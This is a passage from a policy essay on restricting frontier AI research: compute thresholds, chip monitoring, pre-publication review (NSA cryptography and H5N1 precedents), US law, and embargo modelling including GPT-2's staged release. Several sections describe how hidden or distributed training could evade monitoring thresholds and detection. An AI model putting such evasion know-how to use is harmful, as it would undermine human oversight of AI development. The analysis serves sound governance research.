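or about 5.5×10²⁰ a day. The table gives the time that this cluster and three larger ones would need for runs of different sizes.

| H100-equivalents | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 days | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 3 days |

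Only the cluster in the first row could lawfully operate without monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times for it, 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume 50 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast on these chips as 16-bit. A skilled group might come close to that performance, so five years is a cautious estimate of how long the limit would delay someone.

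This leaves a lot of room for university research. A run of 10²² FLOP can train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 240 billion tokens. A laboratory with 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, could run about 200 experiments a year at 10²¹ FLOP each. Experiments of that size would have been enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue. The laboratory would need no permission to run them or publish the results. Universities with bigger clusters would have to keep them in declared facilities, but they could still own the chips and use them remotely, and runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval.

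All six of the imagined papers in the previous section could be published. Only the neuroscientists might need permission, and only to run their computation. Their 32 H100s exceed the cluster limit, and two weeks of continuous training would use about 1.5×10²² FLOP. They could ask for an exemption under Article IV, which lets the technical body exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities it considers safe. An exemption can give runs in the middle band presumed approval, or even allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

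A hidden project would benefit from the same freedom. Its operators would break the law if they passed 10²² FLOP without reporting the run, but probably nobody would notice if they used 16 unmonitored chips, which could reach 10²³ FLOP in six months. The approved list is therefore hard to enforce in the lower part of the band it covers.

MIRI accepted this risk partly because models trained with 10²² FLOP had seemed harmless so far, and partly because its agreement would also restrict research. The second reason no longer applies if publication is free. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 100, so algorithmic progress of three- to tenfold a year would close the gap in about two to four years. Progress at this scale may well be slower, since the largest past gains came mostly in big runs, but unmonitored training runs would still become more dangerous over time.

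### Monitoring that does not exist yet

This option depends on governments knowing where the chips are and what they are doing. No system for this is in place. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips with built-in monitoring secure enough for use between rival states would take two to five years to develop. Replacing or retrofitting existing chips would take longer.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose starting with cruder methods. Inspectors would work at each declared facility, with tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system could reliably control declared facilities, because complete shutdown is always available as a last resort. But they assess only technical feasibility, and governments may not be willing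 to switch off data centers that people rely on.

Better tools are in development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent workshop papers describes three:

- A classifier that uses measurements such as memory use and power consumption to detect when a chip is training a model.
- A gateway that records and encrypts everything entering or leaving a data center, so that auditors can later check the operator's account.
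- A way to reproduce the output of an already trained model exactly, to confirm that a chip ran the declared software.

These would help inspectors find undeclared training on monitored chips, but inspectors would still need access to the code to tell whether a declared run uses an unapproved optimizer. The crude version with inspectors on site is therefore closer to what regulators need for an approved list than the more sophisticated chip technology.

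### Published methods on hidden chips

Even perfect monitoring of declared chips would miss undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could find most facilities with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. A facility of that size draws about 10 megawatts and has conspicuous cooling equipment, while one with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container. In one test, an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

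This is only one public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But hidden facilities are harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents is enough for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. If someone publishes a method that halves the computation needed, the same cluster can train an equally capable model in two weeks.

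Hidden projects could also spread their chips across many small sites and train one model over the internet. MIRI describes a simulation by Robi Rahman in which such a project could pass 10²⁶ FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware, without any site being large enough to trigger monitoring. MIRI has since proposed counting a cluster's memory as well as its speed. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), this would nearly double the cost of evasion.

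One reply to this objection is that few companies can make advanced AI chips, so governments could track new ones from the factory and stop the hidden stock from growing. The existing stock would also lose value, because AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years. A network of thousands of secret sites would need many technicians, any of whom might report it. A publication ban would not find the hidden chips either.

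These replies show that a hidden project would be difficult, but free publication could still help one. Under a rule that restricted only use, the project could read everyone else's results, while a ban would limit it to its own research and whatever it could steal. This advantage would grow every year that research continued. Methods for decentralized training would help a hidden project most, so there is a good case for restricting their publication even if everything else can be published freely.

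### Harmless work waiting for approval

Suppose a hospital group designs a new architecture for reading scans and needs 3×10²² FLOP to train the full model. It can publish the design and test smaller versions immediately. But without an exemption, it cannot train the full model until the technical body adds the architecture to the list, and either government can block the addition for reasons unrelated to safety.

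Regulators would also have trouble deciding which methods to approve. If a method's main benefit appears only at large scale, they cannot measure it without a large run, and the list forbids large runs with unapproved methods. The technical body would have to authorize closely supervised trial runs, which the agreement doesn't explicitly provide for. It would also have to decide how different a variant of AdamW must be to count as a new technique. A publication rule would require the same kind of decision, but a mistake here would delay a training run and leave the paper public.

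Combining the two MIRI drafts could limit the delay. The November list would stay, but the September deadline would apply to requests to use an unlisted technique in a single run. If the technical body did not object within thirty days, the hospital group could train its model, but this would not make the architecture available for every other large run.

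## Reviewing papers before publication

Controlling use leaves every published method available to a hidden project, whereas pre-publication review could keep some methods from it. Reviewers judge papers one at a time, so they can block a dangerous paper about optimizers and still allow a harmless one. Whether this spares other sciences in practice depends on how many harmless papers need review, how long they wait, and how often reviewers misjudge them.

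### The steps of a review

The imagined group that wants to publish a method for training one model over ordinary internet connections first needs to know whether it must submit the paper for review, and when. Any submission has to come before the group posts a preprint, which AI researchers often do months before a journal or conference accepts the work.

A reviewer must understand a paper's method well enough to guess what it would do at larger scale, but shouldn't be in a position to profit from it. These requirements conflict, since many of the people best able to judge a training method work for companies that would like to use it.

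Each extra reader is also a possible leak. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, imagine people who each have a 99.5 percent chance of keeping a finding secret. If 500 people know it, the chance of a leak is 92 percent. With 100 people it is about 39 percent. (The paper gives 60 percent, which is actually the chance that nothing leaks.)

The reviewer works to a deadline and applies criteria, which could be any of the rules for choosing results discussed earlier. Whoever sets up the review must also decide whether a paper can be published if the deadline passes without an answer. If it can, an overworked office will let some dangerous papers through, but if it can't, that office's delays will gradually turn review into a ban.

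There are four possible verdicts:

- **Clear.** The group publishes the paper as written.
- **Redact.** The group publishes the results but leaves out, say, the settings that keep training stable over slow connections. This works if the dangerous part is small and separable. It would have done little for the transformer, where the idea was the dangerous part.
- **Delay.** The paper comes out on a fixed date.
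- **Withhold.** The paper stays private with no date set, so someone should look at it again from time to time, in case another group has published the same method.

Authors also lose credit for their discovery when a paper is withheld. Wasil and colleagues suggest that authors could put a timestamped copy in an encrypted private repository and publish it once another team releases a sufficiently similar finding. This would preserve only part of the credit, because later researchers would probably cite both papers. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as sufficiently similar. Authors could appeal for an exemption from withholding by arguing that publication would do more good than harm, for example by helping safety research.

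Appeals should go to people who didn't make the original decision. These people need permission to see any secret information the decision relied on. Otherwise, they can only trust the first reviewers' account of it.

### Cryptography and the NSA

The longest trial of such a system involved cryptography, the science of codes. Until the 1970s, most of the leading research in the United States took place at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's alumni magazine, the NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material but still regarded the technique as classified.

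In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers, warning that the society and its authors could be prosecuted under arms export law. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own. Hellman had already asked the NSA which subjects he should avoid, and its staff had refused to tell him.

Stanford's lawyer concluded that publication was legal but added that if a court found Hellman guilty, the university couldn't pay his fine or go to jail for him. Hellman presented his students' work himself at a symposium that October because the university could more easily defend a professor than a student. The students stood on the stage with him. The government took no action.

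It had more power over inventors who wanted patents. That same month, the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied through an affiliated foundation for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that six months later, the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the principles of his invention secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no justification or end date and didn't tell him whether he could appeal.

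Howard Bremer, a patent lawyer for a Wisconsin research foundation, evidently discusses this case in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978). He explained that applicants could ask the government to rescind an order, most commonly by showing that the material was already public. The foundation had not made such a request. The university's administration apparently got the order lifted by other means, and it ended in June 1978.

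Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a "bureaucratic error" because the material had already appeared in the open literature. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) quotes his explanation that middle managers made these decisions and the agency had no internal system for challenging them. Inman added a review by a higher-level committee. But when the reviewers disagreed about a voice scrambler from a group in Seattle, he asked for a secrecy order because he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security". The government lifted that order too, in October 1978.

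Inman then sought a law restricting cryptographic research, similar to the one on nuclear secrets. It had no chance in Congress, so he turned to voluntary review. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed, and partly because researchers seemed more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system.

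Under the system the group recommended in 1981, the NSA would consult the technical societies, decide which research areas to cover, and invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. The NSA would return the manuscripts promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, deletions or delays it proposed. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to follow the advice, even after an appeal.

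Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might be the first step toward a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found national security implications in two. According to Wallerstein, both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. In 1989 the agency said its approval rate was about 93 percent. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found that the agency had asked for few changes and that there appeared to be no lasting chilling effect on academic work. But Davida told a reporter in 1989 that the agency had "bullied the academic community".

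That interview was about a paper on fast encryption in software by Ralph Merkle, who had been one of the students on the stage with Hellman and now worked at Xerox. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that, according to Xerox, NSA officials preferred that the company not publish the paper, though the NSA had no record of reviewing it. Merkle had sent the paper to colleagues for comment, and one of them passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant. Gilmore sent it to more than 8,000 sites around the world and could not face criminal charges for doing so.

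Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system lasted for a decade and then "fell apart" as uses of cryptography multiplied, but the National Research Council described it as still in effect in 1996. Both accounts could be right if the procedure formally remained in effect after most researchers in the field had stopped using it.

There is little evidence that the review slowed anything important. The biggest breakthroughs came before it started. In 1977, three researchers at MIT offered a report on their RSA encryption system to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and received 7,000 requests. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, partly because journals' reviewers saw manuscripts at the same time as the agency's reviewers did. Inman later said that strong encryption had spread more slowly than he feared, but he attributed this to a lack of demand.

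Cryptography was also unusually easy to review. Wallerstein notes that the field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA used cryptography itself and could judge the papers, and it rarely found a problem. By contrast, Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development.

### Two papers on bird flu

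In 2011 reviewers concluded that two groups of scientists should withhold their methods, but they later changed their minds. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health funded both groups. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

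The US government referred both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that could advise but not forbid publication. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. In January, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but it lasted about a year.

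The journals were willing to consider redaction if public health scientists could still get the missing details, but officials failed to set up a workable way to share them. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts and new information, including evidence that knowing the mutations might help countries watch for dangerous strains. This time it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

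The review delayed publication by about half a year and withheld nothing permanently. The board's first decision may still have been right, since the board later had new information and revised papers. The case shows how hard redaction is without a prepared system for giving the missing parts to people who need them. The review also came very late, after the experiments were over and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. He needed a Dutch export license before he could send the revised paper to *Science*, so American approval alone wasn't enough to publish it.

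US policy has since focused on the experiments. A March 2012 federal policy required agencies to look for such risks in the research they fund, and a May 2024 policy covered more pathogens and combined earlier rules. In May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, a presidential order paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger harmful abilities. The order also gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but the office missed the deadline.

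For AI, the equivalent would be to review a project before its main training experiments. Scher similarly proposes that high-risk organizations register their research plans with inspectors. He concedes that the downstream effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. The NSA had the same trouble when it reviewed a grant proposal from Ron Rivest, who later used the money to help invent RSA. According to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

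### What American law allows

The cryptographers' review was voluntary, so it needed no new law. Scher cites two statutes as precedents for compulsory review, but neither fits AI research well.

The first is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which the Patent Office used against Davida. It covers only patent applications. Inman said there would have been no question of a secrecy order if Davida had gone to an academic journal. The act likewise doesn't cover an AI researcher who posts a paper without seeking a patent.

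The act is also a poor model of fair procedure. To get a secrecy order, the head of an agency only has to believe that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", and the Patent Office can't challenge that opinion. The House Committee on Government Operations found that one military board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders in 40 years, and that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. Inventors could claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945. Orders could also stay in force after the reason for them was gone. The Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile in 1970, but the secrecy order on its patent application wasn't lifted until 1975.

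The second precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about making or using atomic weapons as "born secret". This means the information is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private scientist with no government funding. In 1979 the government used this rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the author had used public sources. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction. The case ended when a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

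Nuclear weapons are at least a fairly distinct subject, but a born-secret rule for capability-relevant AI methods would cover ideas that a statistician might have while working on something else. She could break the law by explaining her own proof to a colleague.

American courts strongly disfavor prior restraint, which is stopping speech before publication instead of punishing it afterward. Two cases on encryption software suggest how courts might treat a law requiring review before publication, but people often assume the cases settled more than they did.

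Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department told him he needed a license to publish an encryption program. A federal district court held that source code is speech. In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline, and no court to check their decisions. But the panel's ruling is not a precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it a few months later when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, the rehearing never took place, and a district judge eventually dismissed the case.

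Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs on his website. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That ruling still stands, but the court did not strike down the export rules. It sent the case back to a lower court to consider a newly relaxed version of them.

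Using export law would not easily avoid these problems. In the 1970s and 1980s, officials used it to restrict what researchers presented at open meetings in the United States, reasoning that foreigners might be in the audience. Today's Export Administration Regulations generally exempt published information and basic research that scientists intend to publish. The government would have to narrow those exemptions before it could require a license for an AI paper, and a court would then probably ask many of the questions that the Bernstein panel asked.

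A compulsory review would be most likely to survive a court challenge if it covered a narrow class of papers, set a short deadline, and required the government to go to a judge whenever it wanted to block publication. Even then it might fail, because a paper in English is more clearly speech than a program is, and the harm from a better training method is less direct and less certain than the harm from a bomb design.

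### Review as a condition of employment or funding

Governments and companies can avoid most of these difficulties by getting people to agree in advance to have their work reviewed. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld such an agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it to the agency. The government didn't claim that the book contained secrets, but Snepp still had to hand over his profits.

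AI companies can review their employees' papers before publication, and some already do. Wasil and colleagues mention a committee at DeepMind that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations. A regulator could make such a review a condition of a license or a government contract.

Research grants are another way to impose review. In December 1980 the National Science Foundation (NSF) approved a grant for Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, with a clause requiring him to tell the NSF about results that might need classification. He also had to let it review them before he published, and to wait up to sixty days for the government's decision. Rivest's university, MIT, found the wording inconsistent with its policy and negotiated a different version for him.

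The clause had a clear deadline, but it came with pressure from the NSA, which had offered to fund Adleman's work itself. He refused because he feared the agency might classify his results or cut off his funding if he objected. Researchers have little freedom to turn down a grant if nobody else funds their field. The federal government paid for 60 percent of US academic research and development in 2012.

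For AI, review through grants would affect the wrong people, because it would apply to university researchers, including those in other sciences, and miss companies that pay for their own work. Review through employment contracts would reach those companies, but they already have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret.

Doing business with the government can create pressure to withhold a paper, even without a formal condition. Gilmore heard from people close to Xerox that the company had held back Merkle's paper to protect its dealings with the NSA. Xerox denied this. When pressure is informal, authors have no deadline to enforce or decision to appeal.

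### What AI researchers have tried and proposed

Most experience with review in AI comes from conferences, which have looked mainly for ethical problems. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), from the Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups, recommends that conferences and journals divide the work of review. Ordinary peer reviewers would judge whether authors had discussed the consequences of their work well enough, and a multidisciplinary group would decide what to do about papers that posed serious risks. That group would first look for a way to publish the work in some form, such as by removing details, releasing it in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. The report also warns against judging a paper only by the risks its authors admit to, since this would reward authors for hiding risks.

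The NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning, had already tried something similar. In 2020 it asked all authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. It received more than 9,000 submissions and rejected four on ethical grounds after ethics advisers had examined them.

Ethics review of this kind would do little to stop the publication of methods relevant to AI capabilities. It usually focuses on uses such as surveillance or predicting people's traits from their faces. The Partnership gives a new gradient descent technique, which is a type of optimizer, as an example of work so far from applications that its possible consequences are too numerous to trace. It does suggest closer attention to major breakthroughs on any subject. But researchers post most papers online before or around the time they submit them to a conference, so rejection doesn't keep the papers private.

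Wasil and colleagues proposed an internal review, in which each developer would have a Catastrophic Risk Review Board with at least one member from each of its technical safety, long-term governance and security teams. Researchers would consult the board early, ideally before large training runs, and fill in a questionnaire about how publication might affect competition between developers and the risk of catastrophe. The board would read a paper within about two weeks. Based on publication rates at the time, they expected the board to fully review only three to ten major decisions. OpenAI's website listed 18 publications for 2022.

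Reviewers who work for the company would understand the research and could see the paper early. But their employer would decide whether their verdicts were binding, and they might fear retaliation if they objected to a paper that the company's leaders were eager to publish. A company might also withhold a paper to protect its business and cite catastrophic risk as the reason. Letting authors appeal to an outside body would help, but nobody outside the company would know about the paper unless they complained.

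Scher's version is compulsory and would help enforce MIRI's November agreement. Organizations and researchers whose legitimate work is close to banned work would submit their results to inspectors before publication, and automated classifiers could speed up the check. He points out that computer scientists sometimes work in public code repositories, which would have to change for high-risk work because the review would otherwise come too late.

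The designs differ most in who reads the papers and whether they can stop one:

| Review | Who submits | Who reads | Time limit | Can it stop a paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography, 1981 | Authors who choose to | NSA | "Promptly" | No |
| NSF grant clause, 1980 | Grant holders with results that may need classification | NSF and agencies that can classify | 60 days | Yes, by classification |
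| Bird flu, 2011–2012 | Authors whose papers the government refers | Outside experts | None | No |
| Wasil and colleagues | A company's own researchers | Company safety, governance and security staff | About 2 weeks | The company decides |
| Scher | High-risk organizations and researchers | International inspectors, perhaps with classifiers | Not set | Yes |

In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people with papers at two leading machine learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of these, 59 percent agreed that research institutions should practice pre-publication review, 20 percent strongly and 39 percent somewhat. Only 17 percent of those invited took part. The answers are now mainly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT and most of the current debate about dangerous AI.

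The question also described a mild kind of review, a norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethics of publishing, and didn't mention a government office that could block publication. In the same survey, 84 percent of respondents thought that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, so many supporters of review probably didn't expect it to keep a method entirely secret.

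Respondents also trusted some potential reviewers much more than others to manage AI in the public interest. On a scale from 0 to 3, scientific associations and intergovernmental research organizations scored above 2, while researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73. If that distrust persists, researchers would initially trust an AI review run by the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, less than one run by scientists.

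### Who should have to submit

Scher's automated classifiers could screen far more papers than the NSA ever read. But if almost all of those papers are harmless, even a fairly accurate classifier would raise mostly false alarms.

Suppose everyone in AI and neighboring fields must submit their papers for screening, and 100 of the 10,000 papers submitted contain capability-relevant methods. A screen that catches 90 percent of those papers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would flag 90 relevant papers and 495 others. Only about 15 percent of the 585 flagged papers would be relevant.

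Now suppose that only declared frontier organizations submit papers. They submit 500, of which 100 (20 percent) are relevant, as before. The screen still flags 90 of the relevant papers but only 20 of the 400 harmless ones, so 82 percent of the 110 flagged papers are relevant.

In general, if a fraction p of the submitted papers is relevant, the share of flagged papers that are relevant is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)).

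This reaches one half when p is about 5 percent. When p is lower, most of the papers the screen stops contain nothing the rule is meant to block.

Experts would then have to read the flagged papers. If each paper took one expert two days, the 495 false alarms in the first case would take 990 working days, or more than four years of one person's time, while the 20 in the second case would take 40 days. A harmless paper would also wait much longer in the first case, unless the office hired many more experts, who are scarce.

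The comparison flatters the narrow rule, though, because it assumes that declared organizations write all the relevant papers. Barnett's catalogue suggests otherwise, since small groups could have found about half of the innovations in it. If half of the relevant papers come from elsewhere, the narrow rule misses many more:

| Who must submit | Papers submitted | Flagged | Flagged and relevant | Harmless but flagged | Relevant papers missed |
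|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 585 | 90 | 495 | 10 |
| Frontier organizations, if they write all relevant papers | 500 | 110 | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Frontier organizations, if they write half | 500 | about 68 | 45 | about 23 | 55 |

The 5 and 90 percent figures are invented, and the real ones could be worse. Authors would learn which phrases trigger the screen, and those with the most to hide would try hardest to avoid them. A classifier trained on past methods might also miss an unfamiliar idea, the kind of blockbuster the NSA worried about.

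Even so, requiring everyone to submit their papers looks like a mistake. It would put thousands of harmless papers through review, most of them by people who had never thought about frontier AI, and a court would be less likely to accept it. The requirement should apply only to declared frontier organizations and to anyone whose paper describes a method on the very short list suggested earlier, such as decentralized training. The second group is included because small laboratories can find such methods too.

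Everyone else could publish without asking. A statistician unsure whether her proof needed review could ask the office for a ruling, and if it didn't answer within two weeks, she could publish.

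## Delaying publication

An embargo is a compromise for a method that seems too risky to release now but not risky enough to suppress permanently. Researchers in other sciences still get the paper, but later. How much the delay helps depends on what people do in the meantime and how soon someone else finds the method.

### Software flaws and training methods

Computer security has the best-developed embargoes. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, privately reports each flaw to the software's maker. Under the team's *90+30 policy*, the maker then has 90 days to release a patch. If it does, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes on day 90, though it may wait until day 120 if a patch will be ready within two weeks. The maker gets only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

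All of these periods depend on the repair. Publishing the details before the patch would help attackers, but once users have installed it, their machines no longer have the flaw. The embargo therefore has a natural end, and one company is responsible for reaching it.

Some flaws are unlikely to be fixed during a delay. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher's 2003 paper on how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The researcher knew of no simple and fully effective remedy except replacing the whole system with one that has no master key. If he had waited a year to publish, most buildings would probably still have had the same locks.

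Nobody can patch against a training method, but delaying its publication can still preserve the discoverers' lead over everyone else or give governments time to prepare.

An embargo gives a method's discoverers a lead, but the lead helps safety only if they use it for safety work, and an embargo alone doesn't stop them from using the method. To slow them too, regulators would have to bar the method from large training runs until the embargo ended.

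Regulators could do something closer to a patch by using the delay to test the method at scale, teach inspectors to recognize it in training code, and lower the cap on training runs to match the gain. If the method halves the computation needed, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP has to fall to 5×10²³ to give the same protection. These tasks can have deadlines, so an embargo can end when they are done. But a lower cap doesn't restrict training on clusters that nobody monitors. Whittlestone and Ovadya think delay could make a substantial difference if it allows time to build defenses. Where no defense is possible, delay only postpones the harm.

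### How much delay an embargo gains

An embargo of six months rarely holds a method back for six months, because someone else may find it in the meantime. Suppose that other groups have the same chance of finding it every month, and that the first of them takes m months on average. The chance that nobody has found it after t months is then e^(−t/m). The embargo makes a difference only while that remains true, so the average delay gained by an embargo of D months is

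∫₀ᴰ e^(−t/m) dt = m(1 − e^(−D/m)).

This cannot exceed m, however long the embargo lasts. The table gives the gain in months for methods that are easy, moderately hard and very hard to rediscover.

| Length of embargo | m = 3 | m = 12 | m = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 6 months | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| 12 months | 2.9 | 7.6 | 10.2 |
| 24 months | 3.0 | 10.4 | 17.5 |

Extending an embargo from six months to two years gains another 5.7 months if rediscovery takes a year on average, but less than two weeks if it takes three months.

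The extra time can still slow other sciences considerably. If the group that rediscovers the method publishes it, everyone has it and the embargo can end. But if that group is a company that keeps the method secret, the embargo continues, and a rival developer has the method while epidemiologists do not. With m = 3 and a two-year embargo, this would last 21 months on average.

This suggests a rule for choosing the length of an embargo. Once an embargo has lasted D months, each added month gains e^(−D/m) of a month's delay. Let c be the harm to other sciences from a month's wait, as a fraction of the benefit of holding the method back for a month. Assuming that rediscoverers stay silent, the embargo should end when e^(−D/m) falls to c, at D = m ln(1/c). If c is one half, the embargo should last about eight months for m = 12 and two months for m = 3. Nobody has measured c, and part of it, the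 effect of late disclosure on later invention, is hard to observe.

The formula also assumes a constant chance of rediscovery. That chance probably rises as related papers appear and chips get cheaper, which means long embargoes gain less than the table suggests.

Leaks shorten the delay further. If a leak would take 24 months on average and rediscovery 12, whichever comes first takes 8 months on average (1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8). A one-year embargo then adds an average delay of 6.2 months instead of 7.6. Leaks can also come much sooner. In 2022 Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion, its image generator, through a hosted service before releasing the model's parameters. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the parameters leaked 12 days later.

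A product can reveal a method even if nobody leaks it. When competitors see a new model do something with far fewer resources than it used to take, they learn that a solution exists and roughly where to look. If a developer puts a one-year embargo on a paper but releases a product based on it after three months, and the product cuts m from 12 to 3, the average gain falls to 4.9 months. An embargo should therefore also cover products that reveal the method, though companies would resist this much more strongly than an embargo on papers alone.

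The right value of m also depends on whose discovery matters. If ten groups would each need three years on average, the first will succeed after about 3.6 months. A one-year embargo delays that first rival by only 3.5 months, but it delays any particular group, such as a hidden government project, by 10.2 months if the others keep their discoveries secret. Nobody knows m for an unpublished method, though measured lags between leading and following developers give a rough estimate.

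### GPT-2, February to November 2019

The best-known delay in AI involved a model's parameters. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text, and published a paper about it. It withheld the largest version because people might use it for fake news, impersonation or spam. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how the company then released four sizes over nine months:

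| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the released model |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Others had built their own versions by then. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* about building his own version of the largest model. He planned to release it but changed his mind because he wanted to help establish norms for responsible release, according to Crootof's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019). OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

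Later that month two master's students at Brown University released a model of the same size. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience in language modeling and that training used about $50,000 of cloud computing. Google provided the computing power but said this was not an endorsement. The students adapted code from Grover, a similar model from another laboratory, and had to guess how OpenAI had filtered its training text. Their model scored similarly to GPT-2 on most of the test datasets.

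OpenAI waited until November anyway. Even larger models were public by then, but *GPT-2 1.5B release* explains that the company wanted to give the field a complete test case of staged release. The last two months or so of delay kept little from the public, since anyone who wanted a model of that size could download the Brown version.

During the delay, OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to GPT-2. One of them, Cornell, found that people rated the largest model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). Another showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI still had no reliable defense. Its detector caught about 95 percent of the largest model's text, and the company thought a practical system would need at least 99.9 percent accuracy. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the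 delay worked or that it was unnecessary.

GPT-2 is also an imperfect test of the formula, because the replicators had read OpenAI's paper and knew the system's design. An embargo on the idea itself would probably have lasted longer. The case is better evidence about publishing the idea while delaying the code, data and parameters. That delay evidently gained at most a few months.

### Embargoes at AI companies

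Companies now delay papers for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also needed several approvals before publishing, according to a summary of the story, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The company told the newspaper that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad.

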